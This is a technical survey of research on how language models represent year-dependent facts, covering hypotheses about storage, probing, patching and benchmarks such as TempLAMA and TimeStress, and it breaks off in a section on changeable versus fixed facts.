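# Temporal knowledge in language models: are facts stored year by year?

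## The question, and what would count as an answer

A language model has temporal knowledge if it can give the answer that was right at a particular time. A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and it absorbs many facts in the process. Some of these facts change over time. Cristiano Ronaldo, the Portuguese footballer, played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020, so the prompt "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has no single correct continuation unless it includes a year.

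Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, use this example to point out a gap in earlier research, which mostly treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Ronaldo, played for, Real Madrid). A triple is enough for a fact that doesn't change, but a year-dependent fact, one whose correct object changes with the year, needs a fourth part, the stated year. Niwa and colleagues found four open-weight models (models whose internals anyone can download and inspect) that give the right object for at least two different years on enough year-dependent facts to study. The question is how these models produce the right object for the stated year, as they do at least some of the time.

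### Three hypotheses

The simplest possibility is that the model stores a *separate entry* for each subject and year. It would have one entry for Ronaldo in 2010 and another for 2020, and the stated year would help retrieve the right one. Such an entry is a time-specific representation, because it stores the fact and the year as a unit. This scheme is wasteful, since Ronaldo's nine years at Real Madrid would take nine or ten entries with the same club in each. Any year that the training text skipped would also have no entry.

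Alternatively, the model could store its information about Ronaldo in the same form whatever the year in the prompt (a time-invariant representation) and keep a *separate time variable* that works the same way for a footballer as for a prime minister. This would be like a career timeline with a pointer that moves along it. Some papers instead use "time-invariant knowledge" to mean facts that do not change.

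Or the subject could bring up several *candidate answers* at once, with the year favouring one of them. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) found that when a question has many right answers, such as a request to list the cities of a country, models first recall all the answers and then suppress those they have already given. This process is similar, but the models select using their previous answers, so the result does not bear directly on years.

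These hypotheses overlap. A model that stores several candidate answers and uses a general-purpose time variable to pick among them would satisfy two hypotheses at once. The same answer also need not hold for every fact. A model may well have separate entries for American presidents, whose names and years appear together in thousands of documents, and something more compact for the managers of minor football clubs.

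### Weights and hidden states

"Stored" can refer to a model's weights or to its hidden states. The weights are numbers set during training that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Hidden states are vectors that the model computes for each prompt, one per token at each layer. A claim about how a model stores facts is a claim about its weights, but most experiments measure hidden states.

A model's hidden state can differ from how its weights store facts. Suppose the hidden state at "Ronaldo" differs sharply between a 2010 prompt and a 2020 prompt, and each version favours the right club for its year. Weights with a separate entry for each year could produce these two states, but so could weights with a single dated list of clubs, if an early layer had already used the year to pick from the list. Conversely, weights with a separate entry for every year might load all of them into the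 hidden state and leave the choice to a later layer.

In *PRISM Edit*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for a single vector that would make LLaMA-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, give one answer for a recent date, another for an earlier date, and the recent one when the prompt had no date. The facts were invented changes, such as an architect who becomes a journalist in 2027. When they placed the vector at the subject's last token in an already edited copy of the model, all three answers were correct for 98 of 100 sampled facts. One vector can therefore produce different answers for different years. But Huang and colleagues built the vector for that purpose, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training produces vectors like it.

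### How a transformer recalls a fact

All the models in question are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which has two parts. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones, never the other way. An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at one token without looking at the others. Both parts add their output to what is already there. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$, with $a$ for attention and $m$ for the MLP:

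$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a fixed linear map turns the vector at the final token of the prompt into a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give the standard account of how language models recall facts, which has three stages, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), using about 1,200 prompts for each that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should lead to "Apple".

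In the early layers, the model adds information about the subject to the hidden state of the subject's last token. Geva and colleagues showed this by translating hidden states into vocabulary tokens. GPT-2's state for "Iron Man" gave words such as "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark", and across subjects, close to half of the top 50 tokens were plausibly related to the subject by the upper layers. The early MLP layers add most of this information. Cancelling their output over ten consecutive layers cut the share of related tokens by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.

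Meanwhile, the relation ("is owned by") reaches the final token. Blocking the final token from attending to the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%, and this effect appeared at earlier layers than the effect of blocking attention to the subject. Then, in the middle and upper layers, the final token extracts the relevant attribute from the subject's state. Blocking attention to the subject in these layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update had the eventual answer as its top token. Attention is selecting the answer in these cases, since the same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own state.

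The selection does more than copy what the MLP layers have put in place. For 30% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer, so even in this account some facts sit outside the MLP layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLP layers are important in GPT-type models but traces recall in Qwen models more to attention.

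More recent work also makes it hard to assign a fact to a single place in a model. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that a subject's representation must pass through before the model can give the right answer. Across 2,000 prompts per model, this set averaged about six layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, often with gaps between them. For roughly four facts in five, they also found a second, deeper set of layers that was sufficient. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether a model ever uses these backup paths when nobody interferes with it. Still, if a fact about Ronaldo is spread over about six layers, with some kind of backup in deeper ones, a "separate entry" for 2010 has to mean that the 2010 answer can change or disappear while the 2020 answer stays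 the same, since it cannot sensibly mean a separate location.

Geva and colleagues studied facts that have a single answer, and a year could enter their three-stage process at more than one point. It could reach the final token along with the relation, and the model could use both to select among clubs that the subject's state already contains, which would fit the candidate hypothesis. Or the year could reach the subject's last token before the early MLP layers process that token, in which case those layers might add only the club for that year. Both are possible when the year comes before the name, as in "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", but only the first is possible when the year comes after it, because attention heads can't carry information to earlier tokens.

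### Why a subject part and a year part are not enough

A little algebra narrows the possibilities before any experiment. Write the hidden state for subject $s$ and year $t$ as a sum:

$$h(s,t) = e_s + y_t + i_{(s,t)}$$

Here $e_s$ is what the subject contributes in every year, $y_t$ is the shared year component, which is the same for every subject, and $i_{(s,t)}$ is the remainder, specific to that subject and year. Any set of hidden states can be split this way, so the formula assumes nothing. The question is how large the last term is and whether the answer depends on it.

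The strictest version of a separate time variable has no $i_{(s,t)}$ and uses a linear map to read out the answer. This cannot work, as an example with two footballers shows. Player A moved from club C to club D between 2010 and 2020, and player B moved from D to C. Let the margin be the logit of C minus the logit of D, so that a positive margin means the model answers C. Under a linear readout, each part of the state contributes separately to the margin. As an illustration, not a published result, suppose the subjects contribute $e_A = +1$ and $e_B = -1$, and the years contribute $y_{2010} = +2$ and $y_{2020} = -2$.

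| Player and year | Margin | Model's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2010 | +1 + 2 = +3 | C | C |
| A, 2020 | +1 − 2 = −1 | D | D |
| B, 2010 | −1 + 2 = +1 | C | D |
| B, 2020 | −1 − 2 = −3 | D | C |

Player A comes out right in both years and player B wrong in both. Better numbers would not help. Going from 2010 to 2020 moves the margin by $y_{2020} - y_{2010}$, which is the same for everybody. Player A needs that change to be negative and player B needs it to be positive. (The rescaling that models such as Llama apply just before the readout makes no difference either, since dividing by a positive number cannot flip the sign of a margin.)

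Subject and year therefore have to interact, which can happen in two ways. First, the state itself can contain the interaction. If B's pair-specific part contributes −2 in 2010 and +4 in 2020, B's margins become −1 and +1, and both answers are right. Second, the state can remain a plain sum while a nonlinear readout combines the parts, for example by multiplying them. A then gets $(+1)(+2) = +2$ in 2010 and $(+1)(-2) = -2$ in 2020, while B gets −2 and +2, so all four answers are correct. Later attention and MLP layers are nonlinear and could in principle compute something like this from a subject's state and a year.

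The example also constrains the candidate hypothesis. Players A and B have the same candidates, clubs C and D, so a list of clubs alone is not enough to distinguish the players. Each candidate must be stored with some information about its period, or the weights must link subject, club and year somewhere else.

The map from the last hidden state to the logits is linear, so the interaction must be in that state whichever hypothesis is true. To distinguish the hypotheses, we need to find where it first appears. Pair-specific content at the subject's last token in an early layer would fit separate entries, but also early selection among candidates. If the state there were still a plain sum, or did not contain the year, the model would have to combine the subject and year later.

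Researchers have already used this kind of decomposition on variables other than years. Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026), in *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and change topic every four. They studied how middle-layer hidden states in ten models represent the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic change. They split the average state for each combination of counts into a common mean, a part for each count and an interaction. The interaction made up 10% of the variation on average, compared with 5% in simulated data with no true interaction and about 50% when the labels were randomly shuffled. The effects of the two counts are therefore nearly additive. But that task doesn't require the counts to interact, whereas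 a model can't get both A and B right without an interaction. The share of variation is also a poor guide to importance, since a small pair-specific term can determine which club gets the highest score. In work on years, Niwa and colleagues found that the shared component accounts for at most about a quarter of the effect of a year-specific subject state.

### The tests

Six kinds of intervention or measurement recur in this literature, and all of them need access to the model's internals. Partly for that reason, and partly because of the computation required, most of the evidence comes from models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the frontier models of 2026. Niwa and colleagues estimate that their interventions take about 150 times as much computation per example as an ordinary prediction, and they used only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

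A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, that learns to predict a property such as the year from a language model's hidden states. If it succeeds, that shows the information is present in a readable form, but not that the language model uses it.

*Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting the output of an attention head to zero, to see what the model can no longer do. *Attention knockout* is more selective and blocks one set of tokens from attending to another over a range of layers. It can show, for example, that the final token needs to attend directly to the year. Geva and colleagues warn that information may already have leaked between the tokens in layers before the block begins.

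In *activation patching*, the experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If the prompts differ only in the year, any change in the answer must come from the year's effect on that state.

*Steering* adds a vector to a model's hidden states to shift its output. A typical steering vector for a year would be the average difference between 2010 states and 2020 states over many subjects. Zhang and Marin-Llobet's experiment shows why the output needs to be measured. When they shifted hidden states from one count towards another, a probe decoded the new value in 94% of cases, against 7% for a random shift of the same size. But when they tested one such shift, for the language count, on the model's continuations, it did no better than a control shift along the other count. The difference was positive in five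 of ten models, as expected by chance.

*Weight editing* changes the weights to alter one fact or a set of associations, and it is the only one of the six that acts on storage directly. But a successful edit does not show where the fact was stored. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that the best layers to edit are often not the ones that tracing methods identify. Hochman and colleagues suggest this is because recall may need several steps, so an edit can succeed by interfering with any of them, wherever the knowledge is stored.

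The hypotheses lead to different expectations for each test. These are tendencies, and a mixture of mechanisms would blur them.

| Test | Separate entries | Separate time variable | Stored candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | The code for a year differs from subject to subject | A probe fitted on some subjects reads the year for new ones | A probe for clubs finds several in the subject's state, whatever the year |
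| Ablation | Damage to single subject–year pairs | Damage to year-dependent facts in general, little to unchanging ones | Errors tend to be the same player's club from another year |
| Attention knockout | Harm when the subject's tokens cannot attend to the year | Harm when the final token cannot attend to the year | Harm at whichever token makes the selection |
| Patching the subject's 2010 state into a 2020 prompt | The answer moves to the 2010 club | Little change in the answer | The answer moves only if selection has already happened there |
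| Steering with one vector for all subjects | Fails for most subjects | Moves each subject to its own answer for that year | Moves the answer among the subject's own clubs, if a shared signal does the selecting |
| Weight editing | One year's answer changes and the others survive | Editing the subject's record disturbs several years | The new club competes with the old ones |

Some of these expectations, if met, would be weaker evidence than they seem. When the prompt contains the year, a probe that reads the year may be detecting little more than the input. Knockout at the subject's tokens would also do harm if the model selected early among candidate answers. Two comparisons would give stronger evidence. The first tests transfer across subjects. The experimenter measures what 2010 adds to the model's states for other players and checks whether adding the same thing for Ronaldo produces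 Real Madrid. The second tests isolation across years. The experimenter changes the 2010 answer in the weights and checks whether the model still answers Juventus for 2020.

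## Does stating a year change the answer?

The simplest test puts different years into the same question and checks whether the answers change as they should. It needs only the model's outputs, so researchers can run it on commercial models and on open models far larger than those used in most experiments on model internals.

### TempLAMA

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) built TempLAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts that change. They started from a November 2020 copy of Wikidata, a public database that records start and end dates for many facts. They kept about 482,000 facts that began or ended after 2010 and looked for subjects whose objects changed over time. They then chose the nine relations with the most such subjects, including a player's team, a politician's party, a club's head coach and a company's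 owner.

Each relation had one template, such as "Subject plays for X", which was filled with the 1,000 most frequent subjects. Each year in which an answer held became a separate question, so "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" appears with both 2012 and 2019, and the correct club differs. This produced 50,310 questions covering 2010 to 2020.

Dhingra and colleagues then tested whether training with dates helps. They took T5, a Google model that fills in missing text, and trained it further on news articles from 2010 to 2018 with names and dates blanked out. One version, Uniform, never received the date of an article or the year of a question. Another, Temporal, received the year as a prefix, such as "year: 2014". A third, Yearly, was nine models, each trained on one year's news, and each question went to the model for its year. All three were also trained on a few TempLAMA questions to learn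 the format, but none about the subjects in the test.

The scores are F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the words of the model's answer and the right one on a scale from 0 to 100. These are for models with 737 million parameters (for Yearly, 737 million in each of the nine):

| Version | Year available? | 2010–18 | 2019–20 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | No | 28.1 | 19.8 | 26.6 |
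| Temporal | Yes, as a prefix | 29.6 | 22.2 | 28.2 |
| Yearly | Yes, through the choice of model | 28.5 | 21.8 | 27.3 |

Uniform could not give Ronaldo different clubs in different years, because it received the same input each time. It still reached 94% of Temporal's overall score. Temporal's lead was somewhat larger in the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 (28.4 against 30.5) and absent in the 110-million-parameter version (20.7 against 20.5).

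Uniform's mistakes were often answers that were prominent at some other time. It gave Theresa May as British prime minister in 2011, when David Cameron held the office, and placed the quarterback Peyton Manning with the Indianapolis Colts in 2014, two years after he left for Denver. Dhingra and colleagues chose these examples from questions that Temporal got right, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

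Only about 3.9% of the sentences in the news articles used for training mentioned a year between 2010 and 2018. A model trained on undated text mostly encounters "Manning plays for the Colts" and "Manning plays for the Broncos" with nothing nearby to show when each was true.

The Temporal model learned something about which facts tend to change. Dhingra and colleagues took questions that it answered correctly for 2018, moved the stated year forward from 2019 to 2029, and tracked the probability of the 2018 answer. That probability fell faster for questions whose answer had changed between 2010 and 2020 than for those with a single answer. So the stated year can affect a model's confidence even for years it has no information about.

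### How accuracy misleads

Uniform could score so well because most answers in TempLAMA stay the same for years. Tan, Ng and Bing (2023) calculated in *Towards Benchmarking and Improving the Temporal Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models* that the subject's most frequent answer is correct for 70.69% of TempLAMA questions. A model that knew only that answer for each subject could get the same score while ignoring the year.

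Accuracy doesn't measure whether a model's answer changes at the right time. Suppose a footballer plays for club A from 2010 to 2015 and for club B from 2016 to 2020. There are ten steps from one year to the next, and the answer should change only at the step from 2015 to 2016.

| Behaviour | Answers, 2010–15 then 2016–20 | Correct | Changes from A to B at 2016? | Unchanged at the other nine steps |
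|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | AAAAAA BBBBB | 11 of 11 | Yes | 9 of 9 |
| Ignores the year | AAAAAA AAAAA | 6 of 11 | No | 9 of 9 |
| Switches five years early | ABBBBB BBBBB | 6 of 11 | No | 8 of 9 |
| Alternates | BABABA BABAB | 6 of 11 | Yes | 0 of 9 |

The last three behaviours are equally accurate but otherwise very different. A model that always names club A shows no sign of using the year. One that switches in 2011 gives both clubs in the right order but puts the change in the wrong year. One that alternates gets the 2016 change right by luck.

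So a test needs to measure both whether the answer changes in the right year and whether it stays the same between changes. It also helps to record how many years early or late a change is. A model that switched in 2017 would fail a strict test of the change year, even though it was only one year late and got 10 of 11 answers right.

If a player changes teams in July 2016, there are two right answers for 2016, and TempLAMA accepts either. Niwa and colleagues, who also use TempLAMA, drop years with more than one right answer and analyze only facts for which the model is shown to respond to the year. That makes sense for studying how a year selects an answer, but it means their results describe the facts a model handles well. Walat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) note in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* that models often ignore the temporal part of a question altogether.

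### One fact, many dates

Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested each fact with dates inside and outside the period when it was true. Their dataset, TimeStress, has 2,003 facts from Wikidata, each of which has a known start and end and lasted more than three years. They favoured facts whose subjects and objects have popular Wikipedia pages. Each fact has an average of 11 correct dates and 74 incorrect ones in each of three formats: a year, a month and year, or a full date.

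The model doesn't have to produce an answer in this test. It reads a statement such as "In 2011, who was the president of the USA? Barack Obama", and Khodja and colleagues record the probability it gives to "Barack Obama" after the question. For a fact with subject $s$, relation $r$ and object $o$, the model wins a comparison between a correct date $\tau^+$ and an incorrect date $\tau^-$ if

$$P(o \mid s, r, \tau^+) > P(o \mid s, r, \tau^-)$$

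A fact's win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. Khodja and colleagues count the model's knowledge of a fact as robust only if it wins all of them.

They ran 18 models with between 450 million and 70 billion parameters. The five most robust had average win rates of 78 to 87%, so the date clearly matters to them. Perfect scores were much rarer. Gemma 2 27B, in its instruction-tuned version, did best, with perfect scores on about 17% of facts when the dates were years and 11% across all three formats. Most of the others stayed at or below 3% across all formats. (An earlier version of the paper, *Language Models Struggle to Achieve a Consistent Temporal Representation of Facts*, put the best result at 6%.)

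Some of this gap comes from the strictness of the test, which pairs every correct date with every incorrect one. A fact with the average number of dates involves roughly 800 comparisons between years alone. If a model had an independent 87% chance of getting each one right, it would almost never get them all right. The 17% figure therefore means that the errors are concentrated in certain facts. The models also differed in which facts they mastered. Of the 384 facts that at least one of the top five had mastered, only 34 were common to all five.

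Models' errors are sometimes far from the boundary of the correct period. Khodja and colleagues examined the wrong years that still beat a right one, for facts with a win rate of at least 95%. In 19% of these cases, the wrong year was at least one full duration away from the middle of the period, and in 6% it was at least three durations away. For Obama's presidency, which lasted from 2009 to 2017, three durations is 24 years, so an error of this size would be 1985 beating 2011. A person who knew the dates of his presidency would not make that mistake.

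Answering correctly by year also did not reliably carry over to full dates. When one of the top five models scored perfectly on a fact by year, it scored perfectly with full dates only 58% of the time, even though a date in March 2011 is in 2011. Part of the gap comes from uncertainty about exactly when a fact began or ended, since results for the two formats agreed much better, though never completely, on dates far from those boundaries.

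The method compares the probability of the same answer across dates, but it never compares different answers for the same date. Suppose a model gives Real Madrid a probability of 0.6 in 2010 and 0.5 in 2020, and Juventus 0.1 in 2010 and 0.3 in 2020 (invented numbers). Each club is more probable in the right year, so both comparisons count as wins, yet the model would answer "Real Madrid" in both years. The win rate can detect a sensitivity to dates that is too weak to change the model's answer, so it works best alongside the measurements in the footballer example.

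### Prompting an earlier knowledge cutoff

A prompt can also bring in a year less directly, by telling the model to answer as if its knowledge ended on a certain date. The model then has to work out for itself which facts to leave out. (Telling it that the current year is 2015, or fine-tuning it towards a chosen year, changes the year it assumes by default, which is a separate question.)

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether stating a cutoff year changes the answers of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They wrote 675 factual questions, such as who is president of the United States with a cutoff in 2022. Another 303 questions asked for the meaning of words that have changed, such as "TikTok" before the app existed. The last 689 asked about events that were altered by something after the cutoff. With a cutoff of 2018,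 for example, the correct answer is that the Tokyo Olympics will take place in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them came later.

The average success rates were about 82.5% for factual questions, 70.0% for word meanings and 19.2% for altered events. Models trained to reason before answering did much better on the altered events. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72% of them and DeepSeek-V3 on 15%.

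The 82.5% score on factual questions is weaker evidence of dated knowledge than it appears. Each question offered two answers, one correct for the present and one for the cutoff, and the model succeeded if it changed its answer when given the cutoff. A model that switched answers whenever it was given any cutoff would score 100%. To detect this, the test would also need cutoffs after the event, for which the model should keep its original answer.

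A model might also fail simply because it doesn't know the fact. To account for this, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, kept only the factual questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff. With one of Gao and colleagues' prompts, GPT-4o then succeeded on 65% of these questions, Llama 3.3 70B on 68% and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 81%, so the models often failed to set aside current facts that they knew.

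They also collected 900 historical events from the 13th to the 21st century that Llama 3.3 70B could date to the correct year. They asked the model whether each event had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before it. The right answer was always "no". The model gave it 67% of the time when the cutoff fell in the year of the event and 75% of the time when it fell nine years earlier. Its errors were therefore failures to apply a year that it knew.

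Asking the model to write two short statements before answering, first restating its cutoff and then recalling relevant facts with their years, raised its average success rate from 72% to nearly 90%. Here too, no cutoff came after the event, so a greater tendency to say "no" could explain some of the gain. But the basic failure is hard to attribute to missing knowledge.

These rates depend heavily on which questions are asked. GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of the altered events in Gao and colleagues' test, but Asai and colleagues got 57% on their filtered set with the same prompt and a similar measure. The gap between kinds of question is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

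All the models in both studies came out before 2026. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) included newer ones in *Chronologic*, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Their benchmark has 866 questions based on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, and models have to answer as someone from a stated time and background would. They found progress, but no model represented these settings fully convincingly. Reasoning models could usually recognise their own weak answers when shown better ones alongside, which again suggests that models fail to use some of their knowledge. However, most of the questions concern style, inference and point of view, so a high score would not show that a model's answer about a footballer's club changes at the right year.

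### What wrong answers can add

*How Far Is Too Far?*, a thesis from the University of Gothenburg, looks at wrong answers more directly. It tests four small models, with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, on 1,140 questions based on Wikipedia. The questions cover five relations and either name a year ("as of 2015") or count back from a reference year ("five years ago"). Accuracy fell gradually as the questions went further back, with no sharp cutoff. In three of the four models, where failures began depended more on how prominent the subject was than on how the question expressed time.

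Many of the wrong answers were the most recent fact, the most prominent one, or one from a nearby change. The thesis interprets these errors as unstable competition between candidate answers represented inside the model, so the model may represent the right answer but still give a wrong one. This agrees with Asai and colleagues' result, and with Uniform's tendency to name whoever was most in the news.

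The candidate hypothesis can explain this, but so can the other two. If a model with separate entries has no entry for 2014, it might retrieve Manning's entry for 2011 and answer "Colts". A model with a career timeline and a separate time variable would make the same mistake if that variable were set a few years too early. Khodja and colleagues also found higher win rates for facts whose subject had more alternative answers, whereas simple competition between answers should make them lower. They offer no explanation. One possibility is that subjects with many alternatives, such as countries with many past leaders, also appear more often in dated text.

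Correct answers are even less help in telling the hypotheses apart, as Dhingra and colleagues' T5 models show. Yearly literally has separate entries, since each year has its own copy of the weights, while Temporal uses one set of weights for all years and a prefix. They score 27.3 and 28.2 overall, respectively, and when both answer a question correctly, their outputs are identical. Naming Ronaldo's correct clubs in 2010 and 2020 would therefore fit all three hypotheses equally well.

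A full sequence of answers, one for every year, narrows things down a little more.

| Pattern of errors | Most natural explanation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 is wrong, but 2011 and 2013 are right with the same club | The entry for 2012 is missing | Two candidates are nearly tied, and small differences between prompts decide |
| Most players change club about a year late | A shared time variable is slightly off | News and web pages go on mentioning old clubs after a transfer |
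| Wrong answers are the player's most famous club, whatever the year | The year has too little influence on a choice among candidates | The model falls back on a default when it has no entry for that year |

The last pattern is easier to interpret with the probabilities of all the player's clubs, not just the top answer. If the right club is a close second in most of the years the model gets wrong, and its probability rises when he joins and falls when he leaves, the model has the knowledge but fails to select the right club. If the club's probability doesn't change with the year, the model may never have learned when he played there. These probabilities come from the end of the computation, after the model has combined the player and the year, so they can't show whether the model represented the other clubs before it used the year.

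## Reading years and changeability from hidden states

Probes can read information from a model's hidden states before the model has computed an answer. Three studies have trained probes to read when a person died, how far apart two years are, and whether a fact is the kind that changes. None probed a year-dependent fact with a stated year, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether facts are stored year by year. The largest model probed has 72 billion parameters.

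### Dating people, songs and headlines

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes to predict dates from the hidden states of language models. One dataset had 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. Another had 31,321 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and a third had 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. (Three more datasets paired places with their latitude and longitude.) Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name or headline through a model, usually with nothing else in the prompt, and saved the hidden state at the last token at every layer. They used Llama 2 in three sizes and six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

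The probe was a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. If each row of $A$ is a hidden state and $Y$ holds the true dates, the probe's weights are

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2$$

The first term penalises wrong dates. The second keeps the weights small. A Llama 2 hidden state has 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions, so a probe without this penalty can easily fit accidental patterns. Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation and then tested the probe on names it hadn't been trained on.

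They report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true dates that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average date scores about 0. These are the results 60% of the way through the layers, with the score of a nonlinear probe (a small neural network) in brackets:

| Model | Historical figures | Songs, films and books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
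| Llama 2 7B | 0.785 (0.775) | 0.788 (0.746) | 0.564 (0.467) |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.804 (0.818) | 0.806 (0.808) | 0.645 (0.656) |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.835 (0.839) | 0.885 (0.884) | 0.746 (0.739) |

The nonlinear probe was never more than 0.014 better, so a weighted sum of the hidden state's dimensions recovers about as much as a more flexible method. $R^2$ rose through the first half of the layers, then levelled off. Asking for the date in the prompt made little difference, which suggests that the model adds this information whenever it reads the name.

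A probe could score well even if the hidden state contained only a separate marker for each century, because it could learn a date for each marker. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left whole centuries of historical figures, decades of songs, films and books, or years of headlines out of the training data, and tested the probe on the missing period. For each item, they measured the share of other items' predictions that fell closer to its true date than its own prediction did. Random guessing would give 50%. For Llama 2 70B, leaving out the period raised this error only from 11.5% to 11.9% for historical figures, from 10.5% to 12.2% for songs, films and books, and from 18.2% to 20.0% for headlines. A probe relying on separate markers for those periods would have done much worse, although Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that markers with other boundaries could still explain the result.

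They also left out whole types of entity. This made no difference for historical figures, but the error for songs, films and books rose from 15.9% to 27.1%. The predicted dates were still largely in the right order, so the error seems to come from a shift in the scale.

Much of this can be done without a transformer. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the test on historical figures with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it usually appears near. The average of the vectors in a person's name predicted the year of death with an $R^2$ of 0.42 to 0.57. With a vector for each person's Wikipedia article instead, the probe did as well as it did on Llama 2 7B. People from the same era appear near the same vocabulary, which is enough to place them roughly in time. Llama 2 did better than the word vectors mostly at putting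 people in the right century, and none of the representations ordered people well within a century.

### Years as attributes and years as conditions

The astronomer Carl Sagan died in 1996. In that fact the year is the object, an attribute of Sagan that stays the same whatever else the prompt contains. In "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the year is a condition, and the object is a club. The two kinds of fact have different inputs and outputs:

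$$\text{year of death}: s \mapsto t \qquad\qquad \text{club}: (s,t) \mapsto o$$

Gurnee and Tegmark tested the first kind. Their prompts contained a name and usually no year, so the model had nothing to select. A probe might well tell from Ronaldo's name that he belongs to the early 21st century, but this would not reveal his club in 2010. A model could place every footballer in the right decade whichever of the three ways it stored their clubs.

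Their result makes one part of the time-variable hypothesis more plausible. A general-purpose time variable needs a scale that works for different kinds of subject, and the probes detected something like one, at least for dates that belong to people and works. The result does not show whether a model puts a stated year on the same scale.

### The distance between two years

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, gave models years as inputs. They asked 12 models to rate how similar two years are, from 0 to 1, for every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They then compared the ratings with three measures of distance. One is the difference between the logarithms of the two years, treated as ordinary numbers. Another counts how many digits have to change to turn one year into the other. The last measures each year's distance from a reference year $R$:

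$$d_{\text{ref}}(i,j) = \bigl|\, \log|R-i| \circ \log|R-j| \,\bigr|$$

The symbol $\circ$ stands for minus if both years are on the same side of $R$, and for plus if they are on opposite sides. With $R = 2025$, the distance between 2010 and 2020 is $\log 15 - \log 5 \approx 1.10$, while the distance between 1890 and 1900 is $\log 135 - \log 125 \approx 0.08$. Both gaps are ten years, but the one further from the reference year is about 14 times smaller on this scale. The Weber–Fechner law describes a similar compression in human perception.

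Li and colleagues fixed the reference year at 2025 for all models. They argued that fitting it to the ratings would confuse time with other properties of the years, such as their size as numbers. They also estimated it separately by finding the years that each model distinguished most sharply from their neighbours, which gave 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5 14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. Because the analysis assumed 2025, the experiment doesn't show that the models treat it as the present.

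The reference measure fitted the ratings best in six of the 12 models. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, it had an $R^2$ of 0.58, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary logarithmic distance. In the two smallest Llama models, none of the measures fitted at all.

Li and colleagues then trained linear probes on the ten open-weight models' hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict each kind of distance. In the Qwen models, the numerical distance was easiest to read in the early layers. The reference distance was easiest to read in later layers, where the numerical distance became much harder to read. In the larger Llama models, the two ended up about equally readable. The models therefore seem to turn a year from a plain number into something more like a date as they process it.

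Some neurons also depended on whether the digits were a date. In most of the models, about 0.7 to 1.7% of MLP neurons responded consistently more to a number labelled "Year" than to the same number labelled "Number". (A neuron is a cruder unit than the sparse year features that other researchers extract from MLP layers.)

Some of this structure may come from the training text. Li and colleagues gave the same years to three embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and the reference measure fitted the distances between those vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.52 to 0.64. Few texts describe distinct events in 2300 or 2400, so the vectors for such years tend to be similar.

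These experiments treat the year as an input, which makes it closer to a condition on a fact than a date of death is. But the prompts didn't mention footballers or prime ministers, and the models never had to use a year to choose an answer.

### Facts that change and facts that don't

In *MULAN*, Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024) asked whether models represent facts that change over time differently from facts that don't. Their dataset has about 47,000 questions on 35 relations from Wikidata. Thirteen can change, such as a person's employer or a club's head coach. Another twelve are unchanging and usually have one answer, such as place of birth.
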